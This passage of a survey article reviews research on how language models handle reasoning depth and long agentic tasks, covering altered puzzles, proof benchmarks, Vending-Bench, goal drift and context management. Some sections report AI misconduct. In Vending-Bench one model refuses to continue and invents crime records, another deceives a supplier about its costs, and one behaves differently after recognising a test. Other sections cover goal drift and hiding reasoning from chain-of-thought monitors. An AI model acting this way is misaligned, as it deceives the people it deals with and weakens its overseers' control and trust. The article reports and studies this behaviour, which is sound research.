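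The choice of numbers also affects how far we can trust a correct answer. If Alice has three brothers and two sisters, her brother has three sisters, so a model that repeats the number of brothers is right by accident. Nezhurina and colleagues found some similar lucky answers among the weaker models and marked them wrong.

A high score on a problem means less once the problem is public. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month after the Alice problem and solved nearly all the original versions, but did much worse on a new version that mentioned both Alice and a brother called Bob. To see whether training on the original could produce this pattern, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of it. The model went from almost no correct answers to nearly perfect scores on most of the original versions, but still did badly on the new one. This shows that a model can learn to solve one problem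 without learning to solve similar ones, though it doesn't prove that Claude had seen the Alice problem in training.

Reasoning models did better, though many still gave very different results when the numbers changed. The table compares their scores on MATH-500 with those on a version about male and female friends.

| Model | MATH-500 | Friends version |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
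| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

All five models scored around 90% or more on the harder mathematics problems, so those scores barely helped predict which models could solve the friends problem. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged over 70% on three versions, and their scores varied much less, although the researchers can't rule out that these models had seen similar problems. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. The method is still useful, but four to six versions of one problem are a small sample, and Nezhurina and colleagues name this lack of variety as a key limitation.

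### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

Memory can also mislead a model, as in the altered puzzle of the chair and the coat. Malek, Ge and colleagues tested this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) with "unpuzzles", well-known puzzles that they edited until the answer was obvious.

In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The problem is to determine whether they could all end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting changes the difference between any two of the counts by zero or three. For all the chameleons to be one colour, the other two counts must both reach zero, so their difference must be a multiple of three from the start. The starting differences are two, two and four, none of which is a multiple of three.

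The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so every purple one can meet a yellow one, and all 47 chameleons end up maroon. A solver no longer needs the argument about multiples of three, but a model that has memorized the original puzzle may still use it or just answer "no".

| Model | 97 original puzzles | 97 unpuzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% |
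| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

Four people checked the solutions for assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. They found them in 63 of the 78 solutions GPT-4o got wrong, 32 of o1's 39, and 30 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 36. Some correct answers contained them too. On the chameleon unpuzzle, o1 worked through the remainders, found that the usual contradiction no longer arose, and answered "yes" without noticing that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair up.

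Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 unpuzzles in new settings with the same logic to test whether the errors came from memory or from an inability to reason. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. Across these 64 problems, nine models averaged 68% accuracy on the original puzzles, 52% on the unpuzzles and 62% on the rewritten unpuzzles. Every model did better once the wording no longer resembled the famous puzzle, so memory caused a substantial part of the loss.

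Memory may not explain all of the errors. The rewritten problems should be obvious, yet models missed 38% of them on average. Some models may have recognised the old puzzle in its new setting, while others may have failed at easy reasoning. Two of the tested models, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also helped write the new versions, which may have made the wording unusually easy for models to follow.

Newer models can make the same mistake. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) edited 30 riddles in a similar way. In one, a cowboy rides in on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, and no trick is needed. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the edited versions. A hundred people scored 50.5% on the riddles and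 80.5% on the edited versions.

Fascendini and colleagues also gave the models the first 40% of each riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better a model continued a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the edited version. Both effects were modest (odds ratios of 1.43 and 0.76), but their opposite directions are hard to explain unless memory helps with the original and interferes with the edited version.

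Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the most accuracy on the edited riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the least and averaged 91% over both kinds, so current models don't all have to make this mistake. The comparison with people is also uneven. People had paper and unlimited time, while the models answered without extended reasoning and gave a one-sentence explanation. The question "How is this possible?" also implies that something odd needs explaining. A fair test of the strongest models would let them reason first, as o3 did on the unpuzzles, where it came closest to closing the gap.

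In a long task, this kind of mistake could look like a loss of coherence. If a user describes an unusual version of a common job, an agent may do the common version instead, even if the instruction is still in its context and easy to find.

### Changing the structure of a problem

Unlike these two tests, which start from a problem's wording, the X-RAY system, the source of the colliding-pucks problem, starts from a problem's structure. It turns an existing problem into code for a solver, a program that finds values that meet a set of conditions. It then changes the code in a controlled way and checks that the new problem has exactly one answer.

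Gao and colleagues describe a problem's difficulty with four measures: how many conditions must hold at once, how deeply they are nested, how much they depend on shared quantities, and the length of the shortest chain of deductions to the answer. The last is close to reasoning depth. By changing one measure and keeping the others fixed, the system can in principle show which measure causes a failure.

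One sample item asks how many whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by three and contain only the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7. The answer is 28. A harder version also requires the sum of the digits to be prime, and a third version adds the condition that the digits never decrease from left to right. These conditions filter the solutions without changing the basic method. Gao and colleagues call this kind of change constraint refinement.

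In another item, the solver has a fixed total of one-cent and five-cent stamps and must find the smallest number of five-cent stamps that allows every amount up to some limit. With 24 stamps and a limit of 100 cents, the answer is 19. Adding a third denomination is an example of restructuring, because it creates many more ways to make each amount and so changes how the solver has to search.

OpenAI's o4-mini kept a high success rate on the digit problems regardless of the extra conditions. On the stamp problems, both o4-mini and GPT-4o solved a smaller range as the number of variables rose, and GPT-4o's range shrank faster. Gao and colleagues conclude that models handle refinement fairly well but do much worse when a change alters the form of the solution.

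The conclusion is plausible, but these two items are weak support for it. An extra condition can make a problem easier. If a number is divisible by three, so is the sum of its digits, and the only prime divisible by three is 3. The harder version therefore has one solution, the number 3, and a model that notices this can skip the search. The stamp example, as printed, allows 20 stamps, which can total 100 cents only if all of them are five-cent stamps, and then no combination makes one cent. The system's check should reject such a problem before testing. A better comparison would refine and restructure the same problem.

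Gao and colleagues' larger results show more clearly why altered items are useful. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K problems and school physics questions before and after the system changed them.

| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, altered | Physics, original | Physics, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.4% | 66.3% | 76.1% | 43.8% |
| o4-mini | 98.7% | 80.5% | 79.6% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 80.0% | 76.4% | 69.9% |

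The three models scored within four points of one another on the original physics questions, but GPT-4o fell 26 points behind on the altered ones. The altered problems were new and usually harder, so we can't tell how much of each drop came from being unable to rely on a remembered answer and how much from the extra difficulty.

Across all four subjects tested, accuracy fell most sharply when a problem needed deep reasoning and also contained complicated expressions. Either one alone usually caused a more gradual decline. This resembles the interaction between depth and length. However, few problems combined deep reasoning with complicated expressions, so the evidence for the largest drop is the most limited.

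In a manual check of 100 wrong answers from o4-mini, 34% came from arithmetic errors, 34% from chains of reasoning that broke off or missed a step, and 27% from conditions the model invented. For GPT-4o, broken chains accounted for 51% and arithmetic for 17%. Many failures therefore come from execution, even on short items with verified answers.

### Proofs that a program can check

Unlike a final answer, a formal proof shows which step went wrong. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) presents ProofGrid, a benchmark in which models write proofs, check them and fill in missing parts. Most of the proofs use NDL, a language small enough to describe in a short prompt, so a model doesn't need to have learned it in training.

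A simple proof of this type starts from "if A then B" and "if B then C" and has to reach "if A then C". The model assumes A, derives B and then C, and concludes "if A then C". A gap-filling item might hide the line that derives B. The letters have no meaning, so knowledge of a subject can't help. A program checks every line, ignores small slips in notation and reports the first real error.

ProofGrid has 15 tasks, which range from basic logic to problems that no model had solved when Arkoudas and Batzoglou published their report in May 2026. They made the tasks harder by requiring more demanding logic, without using very long texts or obscure rules. They also left out puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, which a model could solve by following a fixed procedure. The tasks that remain hardest require a model to keep track of many combinations at once or to build a proof from very small steps.

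The tests separate models that score about the same on other benchmarks. DeepSeek 3.1 scored 91.5% on MATH-500 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91%, but when writing proofs in simple logic, DeepSeek scored 49% and Gemini scored 94%. On a harder proof-writing task, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini scored 6%. These are older models, and the newest of the 24 models that Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested do well on several of the basic tasks.

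The most important finding for long tasks is that models often write a proof with an invalid step, then correctly reject the same step when it appears by itself. This problem, called epistemic instability, affects even the best models. They evidently know enough logic to judge the step but don't apply that knowledge while writing the proof. A score on isolated steps would therefore overestimate how well a model can put those steps together.

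There are at least two possible explanations. Judging a step that someone else has chosen may be easier than finding the next one, or the surrounding proof, including the model's own earlier lines, may make the step harder to get right. Arkoudas and Batzoglou say that running out of space can't explain the failures, because problems and proofs take up only a few pages. But in ProLong, a few thousand tokens were enough to lower accuracy on a question with no reasoning steps. Some ProofGrid proofs are also more than a hundred steps deep, even though their text is short. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could ask a model to judge the same step with and without the preceding proof.

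### Answers without written reasoning

A model allowed to write only its answer has to do the whole calculation internally before it writes the first token. Researchers can therefore estimate how much a model can work out without written reasoning. This matters partly for safety, because developers who monitor a model by reading its chain of thought can't see what it works out before it writes.

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 3.5 minutes on easy mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff extended the method to 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, tool use and safety-related topics. They estimated a 50% horizon of about three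 minutes for GPT-5.5. The two estimates use different mixtures of questions, so the lower figure doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 reasons less well than Claude Opus 4.5.

The times are how long a person would need with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Some benchmarks already had measured times, and Ward and colleagues ran small trials to time people on others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after seeing examples of measured ones. The researchers then fitted the same kind of curve that METR uses.

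The researchers also measured each question by the amount of written reasoning it normally takes. OpenAI's o3-mini tried every question eight times, and the length of its shortest successful reasoning became the question's size in tokens. Without writing any reasoning of its own, GPT-5.5 answered questions of about 1,500 tokens correctly half the time. This measure doesn't depend on guesses about how quickly people work, but it can understate the size of a multiple-choice question if o3-mini guesses correctly just once after very little reasoning. They also dropped every question that o3-mini never solved.

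| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | about 3 minutes | 373 days | 167 to 691 days |
| o3-mini's reasoning | about 1,500 tokens | 437 days | 341 to 571 days |

If the trend in human time continues, Ward and colleagues expect a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

Critics of the study pointed out that only one kind of task in the main analysis takes people more than half an hour. In this task, a model reads a record of another agent's work and judges whether it contains sabotage. The strongest models do well on it, although they do badly on many questions that take people five minutes. People may take so long partly because they read such records slowly, so their times may be a poor measure of how much reasoning the judgement takes.

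The researchers replied that leaving out any single benchmark barely changes the trend. They also replied that adding longer tasks, in which models write code or call tools, barely changes it, although the doubling time becomes slightly shorter. The first reply is convincing for the three-minute estimate, which depends mostly on questions that take people a few minutes or less. The second is weaker, because a model can do some of its reasoning in the code it writes. Neither reply provides the varied half-hour questions needed to test the forecast for 2030. The human times add uncertainty too. Using only measured times gives a doubling time of 349 days, with an interval of 166 to 1,883 days.

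Another objection is that some questions test recall. A person may need several minutes to work out something that a model can recall, and the model then gets credit for minutes of reasoning it never did. Ward and colleagues accept that their benchmarks include factual questions, but answer that many others depend heavily on reasoning, so the result tracks reasoning "well, but imperfectly". The token measure helps a little, since o3-mini should also need few tokens to recall a fact. A stronger check would use newly generated problems, like the halve-or-triple chains, and compare each model's scores with and without written working.

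Even a perfect version of this test would not measure a model's total reasoning ability. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of agents that could write out their reasoning on software tasks doubled every 182 days. At that rate, it grows about sixteenfold in two years, compared with about fourfold for answers without reasoning. The two trends were similar until GPT-4 and then separated, which Ward and colleagues attribute mainly to models' growing use of written reasoning. A model with a three-minute horizon on immediate answers can therefore complete much longer tasks when it can write down intermediate results and return to them.

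The three minutes are also a lower bound on what a model can work out without showing its reasoning. Reasoning models seldom have to answer immediately in ordinary use, so having to do so in the test may lower their scores. A model could also, in principle, hide some reasoning in text that looks innocent, though Ward and colleagues don't claim that current models do this. They suggest that three minutes' worth of hidden reasoning might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction, but probably not for a long and complicated plan.

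## How agents lose track of a task in long runs

These short items end too soon for an early decision to cause trouble weeks later, as it can in even a very simple business. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts language models in charge of a simulated vending machine, where each decision is easy but the agent has to keep making decisions for months.

### A simulated business

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds wholesalers through a search engine, orders goods by email and waits a few days for delivery. A second agent acts as a human helper who stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, variety of goods, weather, season and day of the week.

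A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. At each step the model receives only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, though it can save notes in a scratchpad and two databases. A typical run uses about 25 million tokens because the model rereads its recent history at every step. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock.

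| | Average net worth | Lowest net worth |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Each of these models had five runs, while one person with no prior knowledge of the task made a single attempt. Sonnet's average was well above the person's result, but its runs varied widely even though they all started with the same instructions and $500. In its best run, it managed the business competently, tracking the stock of each product and detecting that sales rose at weekends. Two others ended with no gain, and in at least one run it sold nothing.

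### From a late delivery to the FBI

Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 simulated days, went wrong when Sonnet assumed too early that its order had arrived. A supplier's confirmation email gives the expected arrival date, but the goods may not come until later that day. Sonnet told the helper to stock the machine, and the helper reported errors. Waiting for the delivery email, or checking the storage again later, would have solved the problem.

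Sonnet also wrote as if the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the actual condition was ten days without paying the fee. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, then emailed imaginary executives about a "critical system failure". At message 245 it announced that the business was closing. The $2 fee continued, so Sonnet reported it to the FBI as a cybercrime.

When the software prompted it to continue, Sonnet refused because "the business is dead". In later replies, it invented entries from a federal crime database and declared the business physically impossible. The last message, number 1,076, was empty. By its own count, Sonnet still had $476, plenty to buy stock.

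Most of these steps follow from the ones before. For example, the fee would have been improper if the business really had closed. This fits the explanation that earlier mistakes harm later steps, and in particular the reliance on a wrong assumption that Laban and colleagues found in divided conversations. Too little checking also contributed, because Sonnet never established where the goods were. Added text is less likely to have caused the first error, because the trouble had started by message 190, when the 30,000-token window was probably not yet full.

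Other models misread deliveries in the same way and then failed differently. In its worst run, o3-mini began writing sentences such as "I'll now advance the simulation" instead of calling the tool, and continued for about 1,300 messages. This looks like self-conditioning, since each of those sentences gave the model another example to imitate, but nobody removed them to see whether it would recover. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the inventory once, before its goods arrived, and then sent the supplier daily legal threats with deadlines that shrank from thirty days to one second.

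Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that the business had failed, but it recovered more than 800 messages later, when it reread a delivery email, identified the date and resumed sales. A false belief can therefore persist even while text that contradicts it is available to the model.

A belief of this kind can also come from training. In *The State of Context Engineering*, Breunig (2026) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro spent many hours of a Pokémon game looking for tea to give a thirsty guard. The guard accepts tea in the 2004 remake but wants lemonade in the 1996 original. Breunig calls this context poisoning, meaning that an error enters the context and the model can't stop relying on it. But the model may have kept recalling the remake from its training, as models did with the altered riddles, and in that case clearing the context wouldn't have corrected the error.

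### Whether a full context causes the breakdowns

Backlund and Petersson tested whether the breakdowns came from too much text. For each of nine models, they compared the average day it stopped selling with the average day its context window filled. The correlation was only 0.167, and they concluded that the breakdowns don't come from memory limits.

This correlation is weak evidence because it depends almost entirely on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 but took until day 111 to fill its context window. Its average and lowest scores are identical, which suggests that it had only one run. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Even a high correlation wouldn't show that a full window causes breakdowns, though, because a model that does little each day takes longer both to fill its window and to reach whatever makes it fail.

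The timing of the breakdowns is more informative. Sonnet kept selling for another 51 days on average after its window filled and the input stopped growing, so growth in the input is unlikely to explain most of its breakdowns. But a full window also starts to lose its oldest messages, and an agent that can no longer see what it ordered may well make mistakes. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their windows filled, three of them within a week.

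Backlund and Petersson also tested GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with larger windows. This is consistent with added text hurting performance, and the opposite of what we would expect if lost information were the main problem. However, each setting had only five runs, and the results varied greatly from run to run.

### Vending machines in 2026

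Andon Labs, which Backlund and Petersson founded, released a successor, *Vending-Bench 2*, that simulates a full year over 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may now overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an unofficial summary, gives a context limit of 69,000 tokens, beyond which the harness trims older text. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

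| Model | Average balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from a Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (15 November 2026). Andon Labs published the other figures in September.

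The best runs no longer show a gradual loss of activity. In the 2025 experiment, every model used its tools less as time passed, with a marked drop after about 120 days. Andon Labs reports that the top models now use them at a steady rate all year, "with no signs of performance degradation". Better note-taking tools may have helped, but the new simulation is also harder, because it is longer and its suppliers are less honest, so the models have very probably improved. Some recent models still do badly. Grok 4.3, an earlier model in the same line as Grok 4.7, finished with an average of $35, far less than it started with.

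Between the breakdowns of 2025 and the steady runs of late 2026, some models failed through poor judgement. Andon Labs blamed GPT-5.1's weak result on "too much trust in its environment and its suppliers", according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. The model once paid a supplier before receiving the details of its order, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business.

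Misconduct is now a prominent problem. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes an example from day 200 of a run by Claude Opus 5.5. The model multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. This was dishonest, but it wasn't a loss of task coherence, because the model still had its real prices after 200 days and used them to pursue profit.

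Models still make smaller memory errors. Andon Labs says that they "misremember prices all the time", so it counts a false price as a lie only if the true one was still in the context or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the figure. When a model misremembers a price, the price may have dropped out of the context, or the model may have failed to use it even though it was still there. The final balance doesn't show which happened, so *AutoVend* (2026), which extends this kind of test to several vending sites, also tracks how performance changes over time.

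A low balance may have a cause other than losing track of the task. According to 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details of the original paper, including how the simulation calculates demand. It treated failing suppliers and complaining customers as possible traps, placed orders too small to earn a wholesale discount, and paid 40% more than necessary. Andon Labs considers this caution only part of the reason for the model's score.

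Even the models with the highest balances may not run the business well. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, almost four times the best model's result. The estimate doesn't show that anyone has earned this much in the simulation, but it suggests that a model can remain coherent for a year and still be a mediocre trader.

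### Drifting from an assigned goal

A vending agent has one goal throughout. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose task also pulls them towards a competing goal. That goal may be present in the environment from the start, or the agent may have to pursue it for a while as a means to its original goal.

One way to measure drift is to compare an agent's behaviour with a neutral baseline. In an invented example, a company's agent has the goal of cutting emissions but must first earn the money to do so. Without the earning phase, the agent spends 90% of its budget on cutting emissions. After a long phase of maximising profit, it spends only 60%, so it has drifted by 30 percentage points. The baseline distinguishes this agent from one that spends 60% in both cases, which is bad at its job but hasn't drifted.

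All the agents drifted more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and when they faced adversarial pressure. Agents of different capability varied greatly in how well they kept to the goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up that draws on the same code, likewise argues that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals.

Arike and colleagues looked for the cause by changing parts of the set-up one at a time. They found evidence that agents become more prone to pattern-matching as the context grows, and that this contributes to drift. The effect resembles self-conditioning, except that the agent's earlier actions needn't have been mistakes. In the invented example, earning money was the right thing to do at first, but after a hundred decisions in favour of profit, the agent may choose profit again even when it should have changed course. Drift can happen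 even while the original instruction is still in the context.

### The same job with more data

Vending-Bench and the drift experiments let the context grow as the agent works. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) controls the amount of information directly. In one of its 15 tasks, an agent must find the dates of a student's final exams, which are scattered between a university website and an email inbox, and enter them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same while a program adds courses, announcements and emails. *LOCA-bench* measures the size of this environment as the number of tokens in all the tool results an agent would need to read.

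Each task has five versions at each size, which makes 75 runs per model. A run counts as a success only if the final state is entirely correct.

| Model | Context window | 8K tokens | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 400K | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
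| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 130K | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 74.7% | 38.7% | 25.3% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

Every model's score fell steeply, and Claude went from first place to third. These models date from late 2025, so the percentages are out of date. The shape of the curves leaves it unclear whether more text makes each step harder or the agent just has more steps to get right, and higher scores from newer models won't settle that.

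Even when the instructions stay the same, more courses can mean more exams to find and enter, and one wrong entry fails the run. If every 8,000 tokens of data carried the same independent risk of an error, Claude's 96% success at 8,000 tokens would imply 85% at 32,000 (0.96⁴) and 72% at 64,000 (0.96⁸). The measured scores were 84% and 65%, so extra work alone could explain most of the decline up to 64,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens the same calculation gives 52%, well above the measured 34%. The prediction is rough because it rests on only three failures at the smallest size. It also fails badly for GPT-5.2, giving less than 1% success at 128,000 tokens when the measured score was higher, probably because some tasks are much harder than others for that model.

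Truncation also complicates Claude's results, because the harness keeps only the latest text when a run outgrows the model's window. At the 128,000-token size, Claude's runs averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice its window, partly because it had to look up lost information again. GPT-5.2's runs averaged 141,000 tokens and Gemini's 101,000, both well within their windows. Their scores still fell by 33 and 43 points from the smallest size to this one, so truncation can't be the main cause of their decline.

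### Stopping too soon

Gemini's average of 101,000 tokens is less than the 128,000 it supposedly needed to read. Different ways of counting tokens may explain some of the difference, but Zeng and colleagues also found that for most models, the number of tool calls stopped rising once the environment passed about 96,000 tokens, even though the amount of data kept growing. In one run, an agent had to list all the products in a shop that met certain conditions. It fetched the first 100 of more than 200 products, found no match, and concluded that there were none.

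This is consistent with less checking, and it resembles the shorter reasoning that Rodionov and colleagues found when they put other text before a problem. One comparison suggests that Gemini could have done some of the missing work. When the harness reported the remaining context space after each tool call, Gemini's success rate at 128,000 tokens rose from 21.3% to 33.3%, or nine more successes in 75 runs, although no text had been removed. GPT-5.2's success rate rose by less than three percentage points, and DeepSeek's fell.

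GPT-5.2's score rose from 38.7% to 49.3% when it was allowed to write code that called the tools and returned only the result. The code kept long tool results out of the context and could also go through every page of a list without stopping early, so either or both may explain the gain.

Other failures happened after an agent had found what it needed. One agent correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46. Since it had retrieved the right value, the error could reflect the harm from added text that Du and colleagues measured, or it could be an ordinary copying mistake, which becomes more likely when there are more values to copy.

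### Instructions that stop having an effect

Zeng and colleagues say that agents often forget earlier instructions as the context grows. In their example, an agent was told to add results to an existing file in the same format, and explicitly told not to change the column names. It never opened the file and used its own column names.

An agent may break an instruction because the instruction is no longer in its context, as happened when compaction removed Summer Yue's order to wait before deleting her emails. The harness in LOCA-bench could also remove Claude's instructions, since it drops the oldest text first and the task comes at the beginning. A typical Gemini run fits entirely in the context window, so the harness doesn't need to drop anything. If Gemini breaks an instruction in such a run, the instruction is still in its context but has too little influence on what it does.

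In the file example, the agent may have invented column names because, among so much other text, it lost track of the instruction to look them up, or it may have known the instruction and skipped the step. To distinguish these causes, researchers could repeat the instruction just before the agent writes the file. An agent that then opens the file and copies the names had probably lost track of the instruction, while one that still invents names is more likely to be skipping the check.

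## How to evaluate agents when length and ability are mixed

When an agent breaks an instruction, its score doesn't show whether the model or the harness caused the failure. The harness can greatly change a score. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation scored it at 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

### Two scores for one model

The test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. An agent sees a grid, tries actions, and has to infer the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

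ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model select visible notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the conversation when it grows long. The table gives the score and total test cost, to the nearest $1,000, at four levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
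|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" still beat the Standard harness at maximum effort by 34 points. If that setting leaves little hidden reasoning to preserve, most of the gain must come from something else, probably a fuller record of the game.

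OpenAI had run a similar experiment on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI gives no score for either change alone, so we don't know how much each contributed.

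ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the adapter to see how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI recommends comparing models using the settings in its own products. It has an interest in the higher score, but its argument is sound if we want to know how an agent will perform in Codex, its coding product. The argument is weaker if we want to know which of two companies has the better model, because a difference in scores could come from their software. A shared harness isn't perfectly neutral either. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so removing it may handicap them more than a model that has learned to keep good notes.

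Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage made this comparison. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

### Trimming, summaries, notes and fresh contexts

Suppose an agent is organising a conference. Early on, it reads a long offer from a hotel where rooms cost $184 a night but none are available on Thursday. By the time the agent books the rooms, its context is nearly full.

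The simplest remedy is trimming, in which the harness deletes text by a fixed rule. It might delete the oldest messages, or only old tool results, which is known as masking. Masking removes the hotel's offer but keeps the agent's remark that this hotel looks cheapest. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) tested agents on software engineering and found that masking was the cheapest method in four of five set-ups. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes masking's results as competitive with those of summaries. Masking reduces the harm from added text but does little about self-conditioning, because the agent's own mistakes stay in the context.

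By default, the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI compact their context by summarising it. According to *Slipstream* (2026), harnesses now often summarise well before the context is full, because accuracy falls as the input grows. The summary might include "cheapest hotel, about $180" but leave out Thursday. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summaries lose exact numbers and exceptions to rules first.

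A better summary would help but couldn't remove the problem. *KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can lead to the same summary. An offer with rooms on Thursday and one without could both become "cheapest hotel, about $180", and the model then couldn't tell them apart. Whoever writes the summary has to decide what matters before knowing what later steps will need.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* measured such losses in 44 real coding sessions, where users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. About 81% survived. Compaction lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The sample is small, and a language model picked out the constraints. Models also differ in how much they drop. In a test with three categories of constraint, GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average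 of 2.73 per compaction and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51, although both had been instructed to keep constraints.

A summary can remove old mistakes that the model might otherwise imitate. But it can also state a wrong guess as fact and omit the evidence the model would need to check it.

An agent with external notes saves information to a file and reads it back later. The note "$184, nothing on Thursday" keeps the exact price and the exception, and takes up no space in the context until the agent reads it. This protects against lost information, but *MarkovSim* (2026) observes that it works only if the agent retrieves the right note at the right time. An agent that doesn't realise Thursday might be a problem has no reason to look for the note.

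The agent can also hand a subtask to a second agent with a fresh context. The second agent reads the hotel offers without the rest of the conference correspondence or the first agent's mistakes in its context, and returns only its choice. But if the first agent doesn't mention that guests arrive on Thursday, the second may choose the wrong hotel even if it reasons perfectly. Chen and colleagues describe a variant called Context-Folding, in which an agent removes the record of a subtask from its own context once the subtask is finished.

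These methods can make each step more accurate by shortening the context, but they don't reduce the number of dependent steps a problem requires, so small errors still add up over a long task.

### Recursive Language Models

In December 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed a method that keeps even the user's prompt out of the context. The harness stores the prompt as a variable in a Python session. The main model receives only the prompt's length, a short opening extract and instructions for reaching the rest. It then writes code that searches the text, splits it and sends pieces to other model calls. The code stores the results in more variables, and the main model gets back only a shortened printout. The model repeats these steps until it stores a final answer.

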